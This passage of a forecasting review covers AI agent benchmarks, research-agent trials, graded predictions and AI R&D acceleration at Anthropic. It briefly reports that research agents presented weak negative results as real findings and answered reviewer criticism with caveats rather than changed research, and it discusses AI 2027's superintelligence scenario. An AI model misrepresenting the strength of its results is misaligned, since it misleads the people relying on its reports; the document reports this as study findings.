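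Giving partial credit for unfinished work also makes a large difference, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's score on Agents' Last Exam from 45.9% to 77.4%. If each task it passed scores 100%, the tasks it failed average about 58%.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors to those two, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work that scores 65% may still save someone time, but they first have to find what is wrong with it.

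All of these tests leave out conversation with the client. The agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need more contact than that. An agent could do very well on all of them and still be unable to find out from the head nurse what her ward's schedule needs. The tests also don't measure whether an agent learns on the job. Brand and Burnham expect that agents with high scores would change office jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time delegating and checking.

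### Research as the hardest case

AI research has most of software's advantages, since it consists largely of code. Agents have beaten experts at research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model faster. But many research questions have no such measure, so someone has to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle them and when to give up on an approach.

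Developers have tried to test this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, and reviewers have accepted a few. These acceptances are weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in. Reviewing is also unreliable. The AI conference NeurIPS once had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

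Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a better test. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to graphics processors and the web. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

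The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents' ideas were much like the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as real findings.

Both agents also gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, though they finished with plenty of time and more than half of their money left. They had AI reviewers assess dozens of drafts, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also broke the rules on paper length.

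A different model with a different harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions, so the harness probably didn't cause the failures. Still, the study covers only two papers, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were reviewing. They may also have preferred their own approach after spending months on it. Any such bias probably didn't decide the outcome, because the scores were very low and the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. But a newer model might do better.

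OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

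OpenAI's claim is compatible with the rejected papers. Its intern works on tasks that someone has already defined, whereas Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to work out how to answer the question and whether they had succeeded. Also, if an agent needed help with over half of its successes, it would succeed less than half as often alone. If it succeeded on 80% of such tasks with help available, it would complete fewer than 40% without it.

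### A short delay or a lasting gap

On one view, other work is a year or two behind software and will improve in the same way. Sun and colleagues argue that AI progress in a field usually speeds up once researchers have a widely used test with checkable results, as it did in image recognition after the ImageNet dataset appeared. Companies could build such tests for finance or law and train models on them, as they did for code. The delay would then mostly be the time needed to build the tests.

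The other interpretation is that much professional work can't be turned into an easy-to-verify task without losing the difficult part. The rule for Agents' Last Exam shows the problem. Reproducing an existing game is easy to check because someone else has already designed it. An agent could become excellent at reproducing games without learning to design one that people want to play. Further progress in software would then help much more with carrying out a project than with deciding what to make.

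The Remote Labor Index currently supports the first interpretation. Its best score rose sixfold in about eight months, even though it has no automatic test of a good animation or ring design. The study of unpublished papers supports the second, because its agents had code, data and computing power but still failed when they had to judge their own progress. The two results are compatible if production work is catching up faster than work that depends on deciding what is worth doing.

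These interpretations imply different results for 2027, but only on some tests. Agents' Last Exam includes only work with checkable results, so its pass rate should rise quickly under either interpretation. GDPval scores were already close to the ceiling in February 2026, so it can't measure much further progress.

The Remote Labor Index has much more room to rise. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew about sevenfold. If they kept growing at that rate, the score would be around 90% by the end of 2027. At half that rate, it would be around 60%. The slower rate may be more realistic because better working conditions caused some of the rise. The other figures in the table are rough guesses at what each interpretation implies.

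| Test at the end of 2027 | If other work is a year or two behind | If the gap is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Above 80% | Above 80% |
| GDPval | Near its ceiling | Near its ceiling |
| Remote Labor Index, with human judges | 60% to 90% | Below 40% |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Agents meet the employee standard on most | Agents rarely meet it |
| Unpublished research questions | Authors would accept some of the papers | Authors still reject nearly all |

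If agents reached about 50% on the Remote Labor Index, the types of project they completed might settle the question, though the overall score wouldn't. The early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. If agents were also completing half of the architecture and product design projects by then, that would be good evidence that the delay is short. If they were completing nearly all the audio jobs and reports but few of the design projects, progress in software would probably not be enough to close the gap.

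## How earlier forecasts turned out

People on all sides have made forecasts with numbers and dates, and some of those dates have passed. The table includes forecasts from Cotra, Greenblatt, *AI 2027*, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It also includes two surveys. In the first, 2,778 AI researchers gave their views in 2023, and in the second, 421 people, mostly early in their careers, forecast what would happen in 2025.

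| Who | When | Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI able to build a payment site from scratch | At least 50% by 2028 | Very probably possible already, but no formal test |
| 421 survey respondents | Winter 2024–25 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 421 survey respondents | Winter 2024–25 | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
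| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | In 3 to 6 months | About half of merged lines at Anthropic after 7 months |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 | On schedule | About 65% of the predicted pace, later "more like 75%" |
| Greenblatt | Before 2026 | Horizon on easily checked projects, compared with METR's tasks | 4 times as long | About 20 times, by his own estimate |
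| Expert panel | November–December 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| Cotra | January 2026 | METR's 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | At least 16 hours by May; METR calls higher readings unreliable |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | 50% horizon on easily checked projects, end of 2026 | Years to decades | Due this month, not measured |
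| Anthropic | 2025 | Powerful AI | By early 2027 | Open |

Some of these forecasters misjudged what AI could do. Others chose a measure that could come out as predicted even if the change people had in mind didn't happen. A first success is also easy to mistake for dependable ability.

### Misjudging the technology

On 14 January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours instead, because she thought horizons might have begun to grow faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

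She considered the 12-hour estimate very uncertain, so she also looked at 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February, the figure would reach about 38 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 196 days, 78 if it doubled every four months, and 156 if it doubled every 89 days. Even the slowest of these rates would end near the top of her original range.

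It may never be possible to score either number. Cotra expected this and warned that her colleagues at METR might struggle to write tasks hard enough to measure the agents of late 2026.

Greenblatt's error about the gap between easily checked projects and METR's tasks matters more for browsers. He had expected a 4-fold gap but later put it at 20-fold. That figure is only his estimate, but Epoch AI's gotree result fits it. He had also expected AI progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, because he thought 2025 had benefited from easy gains in reinforcement learning. By April he expected 2026 to be a good deal faster.

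The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated the pace of progress. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of very difficult programming problems, and the median expert expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The Institute had earlier found that specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

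The experts' forecast was off by five years, but one reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had predicted 14% for 2026, or about two problems, so they were off by about three.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed. Naam's figure of 4 hours for the same model would already exceed all three medians.

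The panel's experts also gave 2030 as their median date for eight-hour tasks at 80% success, while the superforecasters gave 2028. Mythos is only 1.4 doublings short of eight hours, so agents would reach that length in early 2027 even at 196 days per doubling. The experts' date therefore requires a sharp slowdown.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) projected that, if the trend continued, AI would complete hours-long projects with 80% success by 2027–2028. It started from 30-minute tasks and assumed that task length would double every seven months. Mythos was already doing three-hour tasks in May. The projection was too slow because the report, like Cotra, gave a lot of weight to the trend since 2019, and recent progress had been faster.

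### A scenario that ran too fast

*AI 2027* describes AI taking over all coding and then advancing to superintelligence, all within 2027. Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, which is a weaker claim than calling it probable.

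In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. For example, if the scenario has revenue doubling in six months and it takes a year, the pace is 50%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%, and the project later said it was "more like 75%".

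The original result depends on the averaging method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, while averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%. At 65%, the year of rapid progress would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

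The grade for the forecast of METR's 80% horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the project's April 2025 model, which is about on schedule. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published, or about a third slower, because that curve contained an error.

The project also gave itself a low score for its forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR had since run a trial in which open-source developers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. AI Futures Project said this result led it to lower its estimate for early 2025, and that its new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as its original one for the start. By November 2026, it judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change reflects real progress, but the February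 score was based on very little data, and the project said then that it wished it had better estimates.

One of the scenario's predictions for 2026 will almost certainly fail. At the scenario's pace, the 80% horizon should reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of December. Mythos's horizon was 3 hours in May, so it would have to double more than five times in under eight months.

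### Meeting the wording only

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all of the code". He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported the remarks that week, but its photo caption changed "may" to "will".

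Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took him to mean the whole industry's and judged the forecast nowhere near coming true. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), more charitably assumed that Amodei meant Anthropic's. He estimated that seven months after the forecast, AI was writing about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The company as a whole might also have been close to 90% counting every useful script, including those run once and thrown away.

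Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer in October that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said "on many teams" and "not uniformly".

Greenblatt guessed that reaching the 90% would take 9 to 15 months from the original forecast, or between December 2025 and June 2026. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) put Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code in May at over 80%, so Amodei's date was wrong by at least several months. Greenblatt thinks that if he had published his own probabilities, he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given the actual outcome a little more than twice the probability Amodei did. That is a modest win, and a single miss is little evidence of who is the better forecaster.

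The bigger problem is that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of what most listeners cared about. AI writes a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, which raises its share without replacing much human work. Greenblatt guessed that AI would make engineers less than twice as productive when it wrote 90% of their code. Demirer and colleagues later found a similar gap between code output and software releases.

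Some forecasts are too vague to score. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's April 2025 forecast that AI would do "maybe half the development" of one project, "probably" within the next year. Half the development could mean half the lines, hours or features, and each measure could give a different answer.

Two forecasts may also look worse than they were because the benchmark was faulty. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%. The 421 respondents predicted 88% by the end of the year. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the benchmark. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem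 correctly might still have scored only about 84%.

### Mistaking a first success for dependable ability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers for the AI Impacts project. One question was when AI could "build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing". The AI would have to work from a set of specifications, with no further human input, and produce everything from the pages to a secure payment connection. The combined answers gave at least a 50% chance of this by 2028.

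The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year. The payment site very probably meets that standard already, since agents can build far larger programs from written requirements. If so, the median forecast of 2028 was two years too late, which is a small miss because anyone with that median should also give 2026 a fair chance.

But the survey item doesn't specify how often the AI must succeed. A lab could meet the definition with one good site after many bad ones, while a shop that takes customers' card numbers needs a site that is secure every time. Willison's revised forecast sets a similarly higher standard because it is for a production-grade browser.

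The survey's other dates show how uncertain such answers are. Respondents put AI that proves publishable theorems about 22 years away, yet this November Patel moved his forecast to 2030 partly because of progress in mathematics. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. Some respondents said when they expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which put the same 50% chance 34 years away.

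Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026 gives separate horizons for 50% and 90% success, which keeps a first success distinct from dependable ability. Claude Opus 5's copies of FFmpeg and SQLite are individual successes on programs that took people years to write, but a 50% horizon of years means succeeding on half of all projects that long. The low end of his range looks plausible, but nobody seems to have tried agents on a fair sample of year-long projects, so there will probably be no clear result by the end of 2026.

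*AI 2027* predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. Its authors later judged this broadly accurate, though they thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than predicted.

### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on effects?

Patel has written that models become more impressive as fast as forecasters who give early dates predict, but more useful only as fast as those who give late dates predict. If he is right, forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks should predict test scores well but overestimate AI's effects on the world.

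Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts from 421 respondents with what happened. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were good. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research. They were too low on computer use (60% predicted, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity (62% predicted, 82% actual), and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Overall, they expected slightly slower progress than occurred.

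Forecasts of AI's effects missed in both directions. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But they expected only about half the revenue that the three AI companies reached, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she was also much too pessimistic about revenue but somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, the reverse of what people usually say about forecasters.

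The usual belief is therefore wrong about revenue. It is more accurate about effects that depend on people changing their opinions or the way they work. Public concern grew less than expected, and AI research sped up less than expected for most of 2025. Companies can buy AI quickly but may take much longer to get the full benefit. However, these are only a handful of cases, and the research speed-up has since caught up with expectations.

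Some forecasts at both extremes were wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several failed forecasts, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to 100,000 that by the end of that year there would be AGI, which he defined as an algorithm as good as he was at proving theorems in a proof assistant. At the other extreme, experts who expected only slow progress on hard coding problems were wrong almost immediately.

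Between these extremes, neither side was clearly more accurate. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted higher benchmark scores than those who gave later dates. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid progress on them and still give a late date for AGI, as Ege Erdil did. High scores in 2025 and 2026 don't refute that view.

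### Which forecasts people remember

Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits Amodei's forecast, which the blog's writer had put in his calendar in March 2025, expecting to laugh at it a year later. When the day came, he thought that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines of code, or even more. Few people save forecasts to check later, and those who do tend to pick famous people and surprising claims, so forecasts of little change are rarely checked.

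People also remember successful forecasts as more accurate than they were. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* that "He got it all right", and then lists some exceptions. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. It was still a remarkable forecast, but readers who know only the essays people still quote can't tell how many equally ambitious ones failed.

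Any list of failed long-range forecasts compiled in December 2026 will also contain too many that were too slow. A forecast for 2030 can prove too slow at any time before then, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2030 is over. The panel's forecast of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030 proved too slow within weeks. If it had been too optimistic, nobody would know until 2031.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 falls due within months. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance, using his own definition of powerful AI. He also worried that if the forecast failed, Anthropic would be slow to admit it.

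## What building a browser would say about AGI

Greenblatt had to use his own definition of powerful AI to put a number on Anthropic's prediction. Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so careful forecasters instead predict when one system will be able to do every task in a set that people can check. The *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, doubts that anyone will be able to grade this prediction, although Benaich grades his others strictly, requiring every condition to be met.

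### What Metaculus counts as general AI

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part, has two much-quoted questions on AGI. The easier one, on "weakly general AI", dates from January 2020. An early version of its text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

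- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT exams;
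- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from what is on the screen, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its answer to an exam question or name the objects in the game, so a company can't qualify by tying four separate programs together. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that they have one. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

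The harder question is about the "first general AI system", and its tasks need only be possible for some humans. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It describes a two-hour Turing test in which people can send images and audio and the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also be able to assemble a detailed model car, given suitable robot arms and instructions. It has to average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with one answer to each.

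Neither question includes a large software project, so an AI-built browser would not resolve either one. The closest item is APPS, a set of programming exercises that are tiny compared with a browser. An AI company could replace all its programmers with AI, and the harder question would still be open if no robot had built the car. A system might also pass every item and still not act independently enough to replace human workers, according to an analysis summarised by Longterm Wiki.

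### How the Metaculus medians moved

| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In early 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 2050. The Decoder reported that it later fell to October 2042 and then to January 2026. By August 2025 the median had risen to April 2027, and over the next 11 months it rose by another 16 months. Over roughly the same period, METR's 50% horizon increased from about 3 hours to at least 16 hours.

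The passage of time alone can explain about 11 months of this delay. If forecasters think the question has the same chance of resolving every month, their median moves a month later for each month that passes without it resolving. The other five months need a different explanation, which may be that the remaining obstacles have little to do with ability.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, claimed that AI had already met three of the four conditions. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronouns and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Some people would dispute the Turing test claim. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this test was the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Someone also has to organise the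 tests, and it is hard to show that a model trained on much of the web has seen fewer than ten SAT exams. The median is therefore partly a forecast of when somebody will collect the evidence and persuade the judges.

By late October 2026 the medians had moved earlier again, by nearly a year for weakly general AI and nearly two years for the harder question. The forecasters put a 25% chance on weakly general AI arriving by 23 September 2026, but the question was still open after that date. This may be partly because some forecasters haven't updated their answers.

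### A bet that includes 10,000 lines of code

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a longer list of tasks. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

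The AI would have to follow the plot of a new film, understand a new novel, write accurate obituaries, learn almost any new video game within hours, and write legal briefs without inventing cases. It would also have to turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Three tasks are at the limit of human ability: writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays that could win an Oscar, and making discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize. The remaining task is to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert. Joining up existing libraries doesn't count.

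The coding task comes from a challenge to Elon Musk that Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described in Fortune. SWB has 40 times as many lines as the task requires, and Rašić was close to a non-expert user because he left the technical decisions to the agent. His rule against using finished engines also mostly meets the task's condition on libraries. But one project can't show that agents do this reliably, and SWB isn't free of bugs.

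Taken literally, "bug-free" is an extreme standard. If an agent leaves one bug per 1,000 lines on average, scattered at random, the chance that 10,000 lines contain none is about 0.005%. An even chance would require a rate of about one bug per 14,400 lines, or one per 577,000 for a program the size of SWB. Nobody could confirm the result either, because testing can't show that no bugs remain. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* calls the term "silly" and "untestable" and replaces it with a looser standard. In July 2025, traders put the chance of AI meeting that looser standard at 80%.

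The bet has an advantage over the Metaculus questions because it doesn't require anyone to have done a task by the deadline. The judges decide whether the task was feasible with modest resources, for instance $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They have broad discretion, so they could accept a browser with a few harmless faults.

Even then, Brundage can't win on easily checked work alone, because if AI does the other seven tasks, it still has to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Building a browser would help with only one of the ten tasks, which isn't among those most likely to decide the bet.

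### Would a browser count under the usual definitions?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An agent that built a browser alone would be good evidence for the "highly autonomous" part but weak evidence for the "most economically valuable work" part, since software is only one part of the economy and agents were still failing more than 80% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index in July. SWB doesn't show that agents outperform people even at building browsers, because Ladybird is much better. An agent's browser would have to compete with Ladybird or Firefox to count as evidence of that.

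In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with levels. A system is "competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. Very few programmers could write 400,000 lines of working browser in seven weeks, so SWB's agent might rank high on that one task. But Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately, and a general system has to reach a level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They also rate autonomy on its own scale, so working without supervision doesn't raise an agent's level.

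In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI by comparing an AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5 scored a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. Building a browser isn't one of the ten abilities, but it draws on several of them. An agent could finish a browser without getting better at storing memories, because it can write down what it learns in the project's files. A finished browser would therefore be only indirect evidence of AGI under this definition, and could hide the weakness that Patel thinks keeps agents from replacing employees.

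Building a browser would come closest to meeting Anthropic's description of powerful AI. As Redwood Research quotes it, the system can take on tasks lasting "hours, days, or weeks" and do them alone, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Rašić's project is a fair example of that. But the description also requires the system to exceed the most capable humans at everything from directing experiments to making videos, and building a browser wouldn't show that. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers every office occupation, a browser would count as progress in one of them.

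### A sample of the ability to plan and correct

People can treat an AI building a browser as evidence of AGI even if their definition of AGI doesn't mention browsers. Nobody can list all the steps of a seven-week project in advance, so the agent has to divide the work, choose what to do next, notice when an earlier decision was wrong and repair it without breaking the rest. A person who organises a clinical trial or moves a company to a new office does much the same. An agent that can do this across hundreds of thousands of lines of code may have a general ability that it could use on other work.

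The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the agent would be to succeed without such an ability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that agents can plan well in general. They give an agent with this ability a 90% chance of building the browser, and an agent that is good only at easily checked work a 60% chance. A success should then raise their 20% to 27%. If the project were instead the hospital ward's scheduling program, and the two chances were 80% and 10%, a success should raise the 20% to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an impressive achievement can be weak evidence. After MirrorCode and the C compiler, another success of the same kind would not be very surprising.

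The numbers would depend on the details of the project. A browser that scores high on the Web Platform Tests would fit well with the explanation that the agent succeeded because the work was easy to check. A browser that strangers use safely for a year would fit less well, because the agent would have had to make security decisions that no public test covers and choose between users' conflicting complaints.

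### From browsers to better AI

Another argument is that a browser built by AI would matter because it would show that the automated coder is near, whether or not building a browser resembles other work. AI research depends heavily on software, so agents that can build any program should help a company make better AI sooner. That AI can then help make the next one, and eventually learn the jobs that today's agents can't do.

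The benefit depends on how much of the research is programming. If programming takes up a share *s* of the time and agents make it *k* times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If researchers spend half their time programming and agents make that ten times faster, research overall goes 1.8 times faster. Even if programming took no time, research would go only twice as fast. For a larger speedup, AI also has to speed up the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for their results. This calculation slightly underestimates the speedup, because researchers who get code with little effort can change how they work, for instance by testing ideas they would once have thought about for longer.

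Anthropic's own figures are close to that example. In a public report in August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, and it called a figure above two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

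AI can speed up research without making progress accelerate indefinitely. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged these feedback loops "not currently strong enough".

Two months later, METR published the study that led the AI Futures Project and Patel to forecast earlier dates, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and looked at results for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to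 2.8).

The estimate of 1.9 is close to what Anthropic said in August, since it is also less than 2. It also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

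Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR gave. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The study is therefore good evidence that AI is helping Anthropic make models that are better at work like building a browser, but much weaker evidence that those models are also catching up on everything else.

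Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains in informal polls, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, but the two figures could both be right. By the formula, if agents made about half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest alone, the company would move roughly twice as fast.

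METR also heard that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI as an assistant, and much less through AI working alone. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he writes that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defends removing the evidence on what drives the speed-up, because it could show competitors how to go faster, but accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complains that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who takes the danger very seriously, also wants far more concrete evidence.

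Anthropic's August statement is therefore now only weak evidence against the argument, and thezvi reports that Cotra believes the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. therandomarchivist, in *2027*, adds that OpenAI has rated its latest Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement. But METR measured a roughly twofold speed-up, which faster programming could produce without any runaway loop. Cunningham and colleagues' judgment could still be right, since a loop can double the pace of research and be too weak to double it again.

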